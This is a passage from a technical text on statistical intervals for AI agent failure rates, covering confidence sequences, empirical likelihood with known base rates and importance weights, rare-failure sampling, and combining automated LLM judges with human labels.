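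A bet chosen in hindsight can still give a guarantee at a fixed sample size if the threshold is high enough. The work of Ming and colleagues implies that the best one-sided bet in hindsight reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars against a true claim with probability at most $\alpha$, provided the stakes respect the known range. Empirical likelihood with a known range therefore has guaranteed 95% coverage if the cut-off is 0.025 instead of 0.147, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

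This is a large improvement on the bound of Cappé and colleagues, which contained an extra factor of $e(n+2)$. For 200 tasks without a failure, it lowers the guaranteed upper limit from 4.9% to 1.83%, the same as for the exact binomial interval. For 6 failures in 200, the new cut-off gives an interval of 0.8% to 7.5%, while the exact interval is 1.1% to 6.4%. Empirical likelihood can therefore guarantee coverage, but a method designed to do so can give a narrower interval.

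For a two-sided betting interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bet half the dollar that the true mean is above $m$ and the other half that it is below. They stake more when the outcomes so far have varied little, since a gambler can then risk more on each one. Shekhar and Ramdas proved that, with suitable stakes, the half-width in large samples is at most about $2.72\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the interval is up to 39% wider than Romano and Wolf's minimum. In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's interval was 17 to 20% shorter than the betting interval. The betting interval also depends on the order in which the tasks ran, because early outcomes influence later stakes.

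### Stopping at any time

In return for the extra width, the evaluator can look at the results after every task and stop whenever they like. Suppose the claimed mean is true, and the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 20 dollars. Every bet is fair and the capital is never negative, so the average capital on stopping is at most the initial dollar. If the chance of reaching 20 dollars were above 5%, the average would be above one dollar. So the chance that the capital reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. This result is called Ville's inequality.

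The intervals computed after each task therefore form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% method guarantees this only for a single interval, at a sample size fixed in advance. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals together, an evaluator can also report the overlap of those computed so far, which never gets wider.

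An empirical likelihood interval with a fixed cut-off does not keep its coverage when it is checked repeatedly as data arrive. By the law of the iterated logarithm, $-2\log R$ at the true mean eventually exceeds any fixed cut-off. An evaluator who recomputes the interval after each task will therefore eventually see it exclude the true rate, and could stop there. Lowering the cut-off for $R$ from 0.147 to 0.025 delays this but does not prevent it.

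In the earlier test of a 0.1% failure rate, allowing the test to continue after a failure about doubles the number of tasks needed when none fail. A gambler who stakes everything on each success reaches 20 dollars after 2,995 tasks, the same number as in the failure-free test, but a single failure ends the game. If the gambler stakes only half the capital each time, a success against a claimed rate of 0.1% increases the capital by about 0.05%, and a failure halves it. Reaching 20 dollars then takes 5,987 tasks without a failure, and each failure adds about 1,385 tasks. The evaluator can keep testing for as long as the budget lasts without raising the chance of wrongly passing the agent above 5%.

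The intervals in a confidence sequence also narrow slightly more slowly. With the stakes that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend for continuous monitoring, the width shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ after $t$ tasks, instead of $\sqrt{1/t}$. But the method doesn't require i.i.d. sampling. The distribution of outcomes may change from task to task, as long as the mean of each outcome, given all the earlier ones, stays the same. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a version for sampling without replacement, which suits an evaluator who tests part of a fixed list of tasks and wants the failure rate for the whole list.

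### Which interval to report

The table compares 95% intervals for the sample with two serious and four partial failures in 200 tasks, which has a mean severity of 0.02. (Empirical Bernstein is a version of Hoeffding's approach that estimates the variance from the data.)

| Method | Interval for the mean severity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.003 to 0.037 | Asymptotic |
| Empirical likelihood, chi-squared cut-off | 0.008 to 0.042 | Asymptotic |
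| Gaffke | 0.007 to 0.048 | Guaranteed |
| Empirical likelihood, known range and cut-off 0.025 | 0.005 to 0.054 | Guaranteed |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 0.097 | Guaranteed |
| Anderson | 0 to 0.116 | Guaranteed |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.116 | Guaranteed |

Gaffke's upper end is only about an eighth higher than that of the usual empirical likelihood interval. For a claim that an agent is safe, a guarantee at every sample size seems worth the increase, and the usual interval, whose guarantee is only asymptotic, is hard to justify when outcomes have a known range and the number of tasks is fixed. With 0/1 outcomes, Gaffke's interval is the exact binomial one, which most statistical software already includes. Hoeffding's formula is useful for a quick calculation, but an agent could fail a safety threshold under Hoeffding's bound that it would pass under Gaffke's.

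If the evaluator may stop early or add tasks after seeing results, a confidence sequence is the right choice. It is particularly useful when each outcome is expensive to grade. Gao and colleagues use one so that human labelling can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

The chi-squared interval remains reasonable when the sample contains dozens of failures and 94% coverage instead of 95% would do no harm, as in routine comparisons between versions of a model. Unlike the binomial and Gaffke formulas, it can also use known facts about the population. If the losses have no known limit, an evaluator has to rely on an asymptotic interval and should say that its coverage depends on how rare and how large the worst losses are.

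The evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the data. If they compute several guaranteed limits and report the lowest, the chance of error can exceed 5%, even though each limit is valid on its own.

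## Known base rates and other facts as moment constraints

An evaluator who draws 200 tasks from an agent's request log often knows more about the log than the outcomes of those tasks. Grading answers takes a lot of work, but a company can easily count how many of the logged requests were coding tasks. If the agent fails more often at coding than at other work, this count helps estimate its overall failure rate. Survey statisticians have long combined population figures with samples in this way, and Owen traces the empirical likelihood version to Hartley and Rao's work in 1968.

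### Adding a fact to the optimisation

The general method comes from Qin and Lawless (1994), in *Empirical Likelihood and General Estimating Equations*. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of task $i$, and let $Z_i$ be everything the evaluator has recorded about the task, such as its category. Suppose that some function $h(Z_i)$ has a mean of exactly zero in the population. Candidate weights then have to satisfy one more condition:

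$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h(Z_i) = 0.$$

A known base rate can be written as a moment constraint, which requires the weighted average of a function $h$ over the sample to be zero. If 20% of the logged requests are coding tasks, $h$ is 0.8 for a coding task and $-0.2$ for any other, which averages zero over the log. The constraint then gives the coding tasks in the sample a total weight of 20%.

Many other facts fit the same form. These examples adapt a list from Owen's lectures. Here $1_A$ is 1 if $A$ is true and 0 otherwise.

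| Known fact | $h$ |
|---|---|
| 20% of tasks are coding tasks | $1_{\text{coding}} - 0.2$ |
| The average prompt has 400 words | $\text{length} - 400$ |
| Half of all prompts have at most 250 words | $1_{\text{length} \le 250} - 0.5$ |
| 30% of coding tasks use Python | $(1_{\text{Python}} - 0.3) \times 1_{\text{coding}}$ |
| The agent fails on 8% of coding tasks | $(Y - 0.08) \times 1_{\text{coding}}$ |

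Equal weights usually violate the constraint, because a random sample rarely contains exactly 20% coding tasks. So the comparison for each candidate mean is no longer with equal weights but with the best constrained fit, which has the largest product of weights among all those that satisfy the constraint. Let $R_h$ be the likelihood ratio of this fit, and $R_h(\mu)$ the largest ratio for weights that satisfy the constraint and also have mean $\mu$. Then, at the true mean,

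$$-2\log\frac{R_h(\mu)}{R_h} \;\to\; \chi^2_1$$

in large samples. The 95% interval therefore still uses the cut-off of 3.84, however many facts the evaluator adds.

*A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (Qin, Liu and Li, 2021) gives the conditions for the underlying theory. With 0/1 outcomes and category shares, the only condition that needs attention is that the facts must not repeat each other. For example, an evaluator who has used the fact that 20% of tasks are coding tasks should not add that 80% are not.

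*Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference* (Wang, Wen and Zou, 2025) describes how to compute the estimate in two steps. The first step finds the best weights that satisfy the constraint, without using the outcomes. The second step takes the mean of the outcomes using those weights.

### Six failures, five of them in coding

Suppose 50 of the 200 tasks were coding tasks, of which 5 failed, and 1 of the other 150 failed. A count of the whole log shows that coding makes up 20% of requests, so the sample happens to contain too many coding tasks.

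| Category | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate | Share of sample | Share of log | Change in weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 20% | × 0.80 |
| Other | 150 | 1 | 0.67% | 75% | 80% | × 1.07 |

The constrained estimate of the failure rate is

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0.67\% = 2.53\%,$$

compared with 3% without the constraint. Survey statisticians call this the post-stratified estimate: the average within each category, weighted by the category's known share of the population.

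For the interval, let $a$ be a candidate failure rate in coding and $b$ one for the other tasks. The ratio to the best constrained fit is then the product of two binomial likelihood ratios,

$$\left(\frac{a}{0.1}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{1-a}{0.9}\right)^{45} \times\; 150\,b\left(\frac{1-b}{149/150}\right)^{149},$$

which one maximises over all pairs with $0.2a + 0.8b = \mu$. The resulting 95% interval is 1.0% to 5.0%. At its upper end, the best pair has a coding failure rate of about 17% and a rate of 2% elsewhere. The unconstrained interval was 1.2% to 6.0%, so the agent that had met the company's 6% limit by 0.01 percentage points now meets it by a whole point.

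### How much a base rate can help

The constrained interval is about a sixth narrower, but that overstates what the base rate usually contributes. In large samples, the variance of the constrained estimate is $V/n$, where Qin and Lawless's general formula makes $1/V$ the top-left entry of the inverse of the covariance matrix of $Y$ and $h$. For one mean and one fact this gives

$$V = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

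In the sample, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is $0.03 \times 0.97 = 0.0291$, the covariance is 0.0175 and $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The subtracted term is 0.0016, so the variance falls by only about 6% and the width of a typical interval by about 3%.

Most of the rest of the narrowing is particular to this sample. Nearly half of the total narrowing comes from the lower estimate, because a binomial outcome varies less when its rate is closer to zero. Much of the remainder comes from having 50 coding tasks instead of the expected 40, because the coding failure rate is the largest source of uncertainty and the ten extra tasks help estimate it more precisely.

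The variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between $Y$ and $h$, so a known base rate helps only to the extent that the category predicts failure. If the agent failed equally often in both categories, knowing the share of coding tasks would not help. Here the agent fails 15 times as often on coding tasks as on the others, but it still succeeds on 90% of coding tasks, so the category only weakly predicts the outcome of any single task.

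Even if every failure were in coding, at an overall failure rate of 2.53%, the variance would fall by only 10%. To reduce the variance a lot, a category has to contain most of the failures and be almost as rare as they are. A category with 5% of the tasks and all of the failures would roughly halve the variance.

The gains reported for evaluations of image classifiers vary widely for the same reason. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) obtained ten times the precision of a simple average on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but only modest gains on a set of car photographs. It identifies accurate prediction of the loss as the key to a large gain. (The scores of an automated judge can serve as such a prediction.)

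Facts about the failures themselves narrow the interval more. Suppose we knew the 20% share and also knew, from a very large earlier evaluation, that the coding failure rate was 8%. Only the failure rate on other tasks would then be uncertain, and the interval would be 1.6% to 3.9%, just over half as wide as with the share alone.

### Testing the fact against the sample

Before relying on the 20% share, the evaluator can check whether the sample is compatible with it. The ratio $R_h$ measures how far the weights have to move from equality to satisfy the constraint. If the constraint is true, $-2\log R_h$ is approximately chi-squared, with one degree of freedom for each independent fact. For the coding share,

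$$-2\log R_h = -2\big(50\log 0.8 + 150\log 1.067\big) \approx 2.95.$$

This is below 3.84, so the test does not reject the fact. If 20% is correct, a sample has a mix at least this unusual about 9% of the time.

But the test would also accept any share between 19.4% and 31.2%. A share of 30% gives a statistic of 2.47, a slightly better fit than 20%. The sample can't determine which share is right, and the company's decision depends on it. With 30%, the constrained estimate is about 3.5% and the interval is 1.4% to 6.7%, so the company with the 6% limit would reject the agent.

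If the true share is 30% but the evaluator uses 20%, the constrained estimate approaches 2.53% as the sample grows, although the correct failure rate is about 3.5%. With 200 tasks, the interval from 1.0% to 5.0% still contains the correct rate, but its width does not reflect the error in the assumed share. More data narrow the interval around the wrong value, so with 2,000 tasks a typical interval would be about 2.0% to 3.2% and would miss the correct rate.

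The test becomes sensitive to a wrong share before the interval becomes badly wrong. If the true share of coding in the population is 30% and the stated share is 20%, the test rejects the stated share in about 90% of samples of 200 tasks, and almost always with 2,000. A rejection shows only that the sample and the stated share disagree. The share may be outdated, the sample may come from the wrong source, or two teams may classify "coding" differently.

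The test cannot detect an error that affects both the sample and the fact. If the tasks and the 20% figure both come from January's log, they will agree even if coding has since grown to 30% of requests, and the interval will describe January's failure rate, not the current one.

The test can also reject for a harmless reason, such as an evaluator deliberately testing extra coding tasks, which would move their share of the sample away from 20%. The interval remains valid in large samples as long as the tasks within each category are chosen at random, because the likelihood ratio treats the two categories as separate binomial samples.

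*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification to correct this kind of imbalance. It rewrites benchmark questions in different writing styles, but some rewrites fail, and the questions left may include too many easy ones. The correction groups questions by average performance across all tested models and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. This removes the bias if the questions kept in each group resemble those lost. If rewriting fails mainly for the hardest questions in a group, some bias remains.

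A wrong constraint does more damage when $h$ has no upper or lower limit. Schennach (2007), in *Point Estimation with Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood*, showed that the error of empirical likelihood estimates may then no longer shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Each task's weight is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda h)$. If the constraint is true, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and every weight stays close to $1/n$. If it is false, $\lambda$ does not vanish, and an extreme value of $h$ can bring the denominator close to zero and give a single task a very large weight. A wrong average prompt length could cause this, since a few prompts are very long, but a wrong category share cannot, because its $h$ takes only two values.

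### Exact facts, estimates, bounds and priors

The theory above treats the known fact as exact. *Optimal use of auxiliary information* (2021) gives a complete census as the standard source of such facts. For AI failure rates, the equivalent is a count of every request in the log. Some facts are exact by arithmetic or by design, for example when the evaluator generates the tasks and chooses how often each type occurs.

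More often, the share itself comes from a sample. Qin and colleagues explain that an evaluator can treat it as exact if that sample is much larger than the evaluator's own, but otherwise has to include its uncertainty. Using an exact fact lowers the variance of the estimate by $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,h)^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)$ divided by $n$. If the fact is an average over $N$ other tasks from the same population and the evaluator treats it as exact, its error adds the same quantity divided by $N$ to the variance. When $N$ is smaller than $n$, the variance is then higher than if the evaluator had ignored the fact. *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference with estimating equations under density ratio models* (2021) likewise warns that ignoring the uncertainty in an outside estimate can lose the gain in efficiency.

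A safer approach pools the two samples. Suppose the evaluator has graded $n$ tasks and knows only the category of $m$ others. Wang and colleagues set the target share to the share among all $n+m$ tasks, and show that the reduction in variance is then

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{n+m}\right)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

The 6% reduction becomes 5% with 200 graded and 1,800 ungraded tasks, and 3% with 200 of each. In large samples, pooling the ungraded tasks with the graded ones never makes the estimate worse than ignoring them. The likelihood ratio no longer has an exact chi-squared limit, but with 200 of each the cut-off rises only from 3.84 to about 3.96.

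A single analysis can mix exact and estimated facts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) weights the prevalence of AI-generated pages in different parts of the web by the number of pages in each. The page counts are exact for the three most central tiers of the web and are estimated from a counting sample for the rest. The model treats all the weights as fixed, so the stated uncertainty excludes any error in the estimated counts.

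An estimate may also come from a somewhat different population, such as the users of another product. This adds a bias that a larger outside sample does not reduce. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) discusses estimators that give an outside figure less influence when it conflicts with the data, and practically ignore it when the conflict is strong. However, their errors do not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so confidence intervals must be calculated differently.

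Sometimes the evaluator knows only a bound, for instance that coding makes up 20% to 30% of requests. The evaluator can require the weights to satisfy this bound, but doing so changes the interval only if the bound excludes weights that the unconstrained method would use. In the example, the best-fitting coding share runs from about 24% at the lower end of the unconstrained interval to 27% at the upper end. This range is within the bound, so the interval stays at 1.2% to 6.0%.

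If the evaluator chose the number of coding tasks deliberately, the sample contains no information about their share of requests. The evaluator then has to compute an interval for every share between 20% and 30% and report the full range these intervals cover, 1.0% to 6.7%.

A Bayesian prior expresses a degree of belief rather than a fact. An engineer who thinks the share of coding tasks is probably near 20% might hold that belief as strongly as if they had seen 20 coding tasks among 100 requests. Adding the sample's 50 in 200 gives a share of 70 in 300, or 23%, and a failure rate of 2.8%. Pooling with 100 real requests would give the same numbers, but nobody has observed the 100 requests that the prior represents. The resulting probability statement depends on the engineer's judgement and has no guaranteed coverage if that judgement is wrong. Owen notes that one can also multiply an informative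 prior for the quantity of interest by an empirical likelihood, which avoids choosing a parametric model for the data.

### Weights that must average 1

An importance weight is a task type's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. The mean weight over the test distribution is exactly 1, because the test frequencies cancel and the deployment frequencies add up to 1. So $h = \text{weight} - 1$ has mean zero, which we know without collecting any data.

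The constraint can greatly lower the upper limit. In the earlier example, a type of request that makes up 10% of deployment had a weight of 1,000, and a sample of 200 test tasks without that type gave an upper limit of 100% for the deployment failure rate. With the constraint, a candidate distribution has to put almost exactly 0.01% of its probability on the rare type, since any other amount would move the average weight away from 1. If the sample contains no failures, the upper limit is then 10.9%, with 10 points from the rare type and 0.9 from all other requests.

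No reweighting of this sample can satisfy the constraint, because every observed weight is about 0.9. This is the convex hull problem, but here it arises from a known fact instead of the mean of interest. In *Empty set problem of maximum empirical likelihood methods*, Grendár and Judge use several examples from the literature to show that, for some models and datasets, no weights satisfy the constraints.

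Karampatziakis and colleagues avoid this by using known ranges, which let the solution include one point outside the sample, at either the smallest or the largest possible weight. Their experiments predate today's evaluations of language models and use ordinary classification datasets converted into logs of decisions.

As in the example, the constraint limits how much probability a large unseen weight can have. This helps explain how the empirical likelihood intervals could reach 97.5% coverage at about a third of the typical width of binomial intervals. The binomial intervals treat each weighted outcome as a fraction of the largest possible one, which makes them very wide when a few weights can be large.

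Much of the improvement in the point estimates seems to come from the constraint rather than from empirical likelihood itself. With one kind of log, the new estimate had a clearly smaller error than the usual weighted average on 26 of the 40 datasets and a larger one on 3. A simple alternative also uses the fact that weights should average 1, by dividing the weighted average by the observed average weight. The new estimate was clearly better than this alternative on only 5 datasets and worse on 1, with no clear difference on the other 34. An evaluator who needs only an estimate could therefore use the simple alternative, but it does not provide an interval that allows for unseen weights.

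### Sampling where failures are likely

An evaluator who knows a category's share can also choose how often to test it. If half of the 200 tasks were coding tasks, weighted by 0.4, and the rest were weighted by 1.6, the variance of the estimated failure rate would fall by 36%, compared with 6% from correcting for the share alone. Adding the constraint that weights average 1 would increase the reduction only to 37%.

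In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to very rare failures. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within about 10% of its value would take some 10 million ordinary test questions. They tested three small language models on school mathematics problems made from templates, each of which has about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers.

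Failures were highly concentrated. On one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method first samples all versions equally, then repeatedly shifts towards parameter values that have produced failures. It then weights each failure by its importance weight. A fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, still comes from the uniform distribution, which limits the weights. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10.

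In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling for the same interval width. Most gains were far smaller, between 1.3 and 6.8 times for gpt-oss-20b. The best case also depends on counting a question as failed when the majority of 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is wrong, because voting filters out random errors. With a majority of 4 answers on the same template, the method needed almost as many questions as uniform sampling.

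Kim and colleagues do not use the method to establish five-nines reliability in their experiments. Most of the failure rates they estimated precisely with it were above 1 in 10,000. For models that never failed on a template, they report the exact binomial interval after a million samples, whose upper limit is 0.00053%. The method relies on observed failures, so it does not help with a system that has not yet failed.

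The weights are exact because the population is artificial, with every version of a template equally likely by design. For real user requests, the evaluator would have to estimate how common each type is, and the average weight could equal 1 even if the individual weights were wrong.

Kim and colleagues compute normal intervals at a stated coverage of 99% and report only the settings in which 98 to 100 of 100 intervals contained the reference value. This check requires computing the failure rate by brute force, which isn't possible in the situations where the method is most useful.

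A normal interval could exclude the true rate if the method has missed one kind of failure. Suppose it has learned about a kind that occurs on 0.02% of inputs but has missed another that occurs on 0.01%. Suppose also that only the uniform part of the sample, which is 10% of 100,000 questions, can include the second kind. That part will contain no such failure 37% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.02%, and a narrow normal interval around it excludes the true rate of 0.03%. Empirical likelihood with a known range allows for the missing failures because no weighted outcome can exceed 10. At the usual 95% cut-off, a candidate distribution may put 0.0019% of its probability on an unseen failure with a weight of 10, which extends the interval to at least 0.039%.

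## Automated judges as a source of constraints

A known category share narrows the interval only to the extent that the category predicts failure, and a category like "coding" predicts it weakly. Evaluators often have a better predictor, an AI model called a judge that labels outcomes cheaply but with errors. The judge can label thousands of outcomes, while people check a small subset to provide gold labels, which are trusted but expensive.

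An evaluator can use the share of the population's outcomes that the judge flags as failures as a moment constraint, like the share of coding tasks. Thousands of judge labels determine this share almost exactly, and the constraint is valid whether or not the flags are correct, because it describes only how often the judge flags an outcome. The judge's labels cannot simply replace the gold ones, because missed failures and false alarms rarely cancel out.

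Suppose a judge labels the 200 gold-labeled tasks from the earlier example and another 10,000 tasks from the same log. On the 200 tasks, the judge's labels compare with the gold labels as follows.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Success | 3 | 191 | 194 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the gold label on 195 of the 200 tasks, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 194. The correlation between the two sets of labels, 0.60, is more informative. The judge flags 350 of the other 10,000 tasks, or 3.5%, the same rate as among the 200.

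### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known way to combine the two kinds of label is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. It starts from the judge's failure rate on the large pool and subtracts the judge's average error on the gold-labelled tasks:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{pool}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i - Y_i).$$

Here $J_i$ is the judge's label for task $i$ and $Y_i$ is the gold label. In the example, the judge's rate on the 200 tasks is 0.5 percentage points too high, so the estimate is $3.5\% - 0.5\% = 3.0\%$.

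*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at every sample size, however inaccurate the judge is, if the tasks that get gold labels are chosen purely at random. The judge's accuracy affects only the variance. In the example, the variance is about 12% lower than with the gold labels alone. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10 of the 194 successes instead of 3, the variance would be about twice as high as with the gold labels alone.

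A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{pool}} - \bar J_{\text{gold}}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.55, which lowers the variance by 36%. With weighting, even the judge with 10 false alarms lowers the variance by 17%.

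### The empirical likelihood version

Wang and colleagues get the same benefit without choosing $\lambda$. They reweight the gold-labelled tasks under the constraint

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(J_i - \bar J) = 0,$$

where $\bar J$ is the judge's average over all $n+m$ tasks, with $m$ the number that only the judge has labelled. They call the constraint centred because it subtracts this pooled average instead of the unknown population average.

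In the example, $\bar J$ is 3.5%, so equal weights already satisfy the constraint and the estimate stays at 3.0%. The 95% interval still narrows, from 1.2%–6.0% to 1.4%–5.3%. Without the constraint, a candidate distribution could reach a higher failure rate by freely raising the weight of all six failures. With it, any extra weight on the four flagged failures has to come from the three false alarms, which quickly lowers the likelihood.

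The judge's labels can also raise the estimated failure rate. If the judge had flagged 503 of the 10,000 tasks, its pooled rate would be 5.0%. Each flagged task in the gold sample would then get 1.43 times its original weight. The estimate would rise to 3.8% and the upper end of the interval to 6.4%, so the company with the 6% limit would reject the agent.

As with a pooled category share, the variance in large samples falls by a fraction

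$$(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{n+m},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and gold labels. With 200 gold labels, 10,000 judge-only labels and a correlation of 0.6, this is $0.98 \times 0.36$, or about 35%. The width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls by about 20%. (The interval above is 17% narrower, because a sample with six failures follows the large-sample formula only roughly.)

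| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Reduction in width | Gold labels needed for the same width without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 220 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 20% | 310 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 39% | 540 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 55% | 970 |

A million judge labels would raise the reduction at a correlation of 0.6 only from 35% to 36%, whereas a judge with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 63%. The formula uses the square of the correlation, so a judge that was consistently wrong would be as useful as one that was consistently right.

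Pooling also raises the cut-off, as it did for the category share. Wang and colleagues prove that the limit of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. For a single mean there is only one, with the weight

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

which multiplies the cut-off. In the example this changes the cut-off only from 3.84 to 3.88. With 200 judge-only labels instead of 10,000, it would be 4.92.

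A judge cannot make up for a gold sample without failures, because such a sample contains no evidence about whether flagged tasks fail more often than others. If all 200 gold labels were successes, restricting the support to the sample would still give an interval from 0 to 0. If the judge also flagged the same share of the gold sample as of the pool, using the known range would give an upper limit of 0.96%, the same as without a judge.

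The constraint can use a judge's numerical score instead of a yes-or-no label. It can also use the scores of several judges, or combine a score with facts such as the length of the prompt. The ideal function to use in the constraint is the probability of failure given all of this information. An evaluator can estimate this function from the gold labels by cross-fitting, which means splitting the tasks into groups and estimating the function for each group from the gold labels in the other groups.

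Wang and colleagues tested both approaches in simulations with 100 gold labels, 100 to 3,000 prediction-only labels and a stated coverage of 90%. All the methods they compared had total coverage close to 90%. But with skewed data, intervals from the tuned versions of prediction-powered inference missed the true value noticeably more often on one side than on the other, while the errors of the empirical likelihood intervals were better balanced. This balance is useful for safety claims, which depend only on the upper end of the interval. Simple functions chosen in advance gave the smallest errors, but they had an advantage in this simulation because the ideal function was a combination of them. Cross-fitting did worse because it had only 100 labels to learn from.

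In one application, a model trained on red wines predicted expert quality scores for 4,898 white wines from chemical measurements. The goal was to estimate the relation between quality and two of the measurements, rather than a mean. With expert scores for a tenth of the wines, the empirical likelihood method had 21% of the squared error of using those scores alone, and the original prediction-powered inference method had 27%. With expert scores for half of the wines, the figures were 19% and 116%, so the original method was less accurate than ignoring the predictions.

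### Choosing which outcomes people check

The methods so far give every task the same chance of a gold label, although some outcomes are harder to predict than others. In the example, about 57% of flagged tasks fail, so their gold labels are very uncertain, while only 1% of passed tasks fail. An evaluator who knew these rates in advance could divide the 200 gold labels better, with about 30 for flagged tasks and 170 for passed ones, instead of 7 and 193. The judge would then lower the variance by 54% instead of 36%.

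Gao and colleagues learn such a rule while the evaluation runs. For each task $t$, the system computes an audit probability $\pi_t$ from the judges' outputs and earlier gold labels, and then decides at random whether to request a gold label. Let $R_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The method stacks two kinds of equation, both of which average zero at the true mean $\mu$:

$$A_t = \frac{R_t}{\pi_t}(Y_t - \mu), \qquad B_t = \Big(\frac{R_t}{\pi_t} - 1\Big)h_t.$$

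The first equation corrects for unequal auditing. If a task had a one-in-four chance of an audit, its gold label counts four times. In the second equation, $h_t$ contains a prediction of the gold label from the judges' outputs, and $B_t$ compares that prediction on the weighted audited tasks with that prediction on all tasks. Empirical likelihood then reweights all the tasks, audited or not, so that both equations hold.

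The equations average zero because the system sets the audit probabilities and draws the audits at random, so no assumptions about the judges are needed. Coverage stayed above 95% in simulations where the judges were strongly biased, where they were highly correlated, and where they all failed on the same 8% of items.

The best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the gold label given the information available before the audit, with a minimum so that every task has some chance of an audit. In the simulations, auditing tasks where several judges disagreed did markedly worse than uniform random auditing. Disagreement among judges can be a poor guide to how hard people's labels are to predict.

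To construct the interval, Gao and colleagues combine the stacked equations into one score, choosing the combination from earlier data only, and bet on that score to get a confidence sequence. Betting on each equation separately would also be valid, but it would need more evidence to exclude a mean.

One test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. The target was the share of votes with which the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed, about 62%, rather than a failure rate. Three cheaper models served as judges. The method needed about 870 human labels for an interval of width 0.10, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. For the prevalence of misinformation in a set of news headlines, the numbers were 616 and 742.

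The competing methods also gave confidence sequences, and that guarantee accounts for much of the labeling required. If the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance, a normal interval for an agreement rate of 62% needs only about 360 randomly chosen human labels, and no judge, to reach a width of 0.10. The method also has a version for a fixed number of tasks, with asymptotic coverage. On simulated data with about 2,000 gold labels, this version's intervals averaged 0.034 in width, compared with 0.044 for a normal interval from as many random gold labels.

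All the means in these experiments were between 0.50 and 0.62, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. In the example above, with 30 and 170 gold labels, a passed task has a 1.7% chance of an audit, and each failure found in an audit of these tasks counts as 58 failures. A confidence sequence has to allow for such large values even if none occur, which could make it wide when failures are rare. A higher minimum audit probability limits the weights but leaves fewer gold labels for flagged tasks.

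### Bounding the judge's error rates

A different approach models the judge's errors directly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe the judge by its true-positive rate $t$, the probability that it flags a failure, and its false-positive rate $f$, the probability that it flags a success. With failure rate $\theta$, the judge flags a task with probability $p = f + (t-f)\theta$. The log-likelihood of all the labels is

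$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\theta t) + n_{10}\log\big(\theta(1-t)\big) + n_{01}\log\big((1-\theta)f\big)\\ &+ n_{00}\log\big((1-\theta)(1-f)\big) + \tilde n_1\log p + \tilde n_0\log(1-p).\end{aligned}$$

The first four counts come from the gold-labelled tasks. For example, $n_{10}$ is the number of failures that the judge passed, here 2. The last two are the numbers of flagged and passed tasks in the judge-only pool. The model is parametric, but for 0/1 labels it includes every joint distribution of the two labels. Maximising the likelihood without further restrictions gives the same estimate as the empirical likelihood constraint, and the same large-sample variance as tuned prediction-powered inference.

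Shen and colleagues restrict $t$ and $f$ to 75% credible intervals, each computed from the gold-labelled tasks with a uniform prior. In the example, $t$ must lie between about 43% and 81%, and $f$ between 1.0% and 3.2%. The bounds change the estimate only if the judge flags less than about 2% or more than about 7% of all tasks. Outside that range, the gold sample and the pool differ so much that a fit without the bounds would need implausible error rates for the judge.

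The bounds lower the variance but add some bias. To study this trade-off, Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which the evaluator fixes both rates at single values. If these values are wrong, more data does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, an error in the false-positive rate $f$ matters far more than one in the true-positive rate $t$. By their formula, fixing $f$ one percentage point too high in the example would lower the estimated failure rate by about 1.4 points, almost half its value. The same error in $t$ would change it by only 0.04 points.

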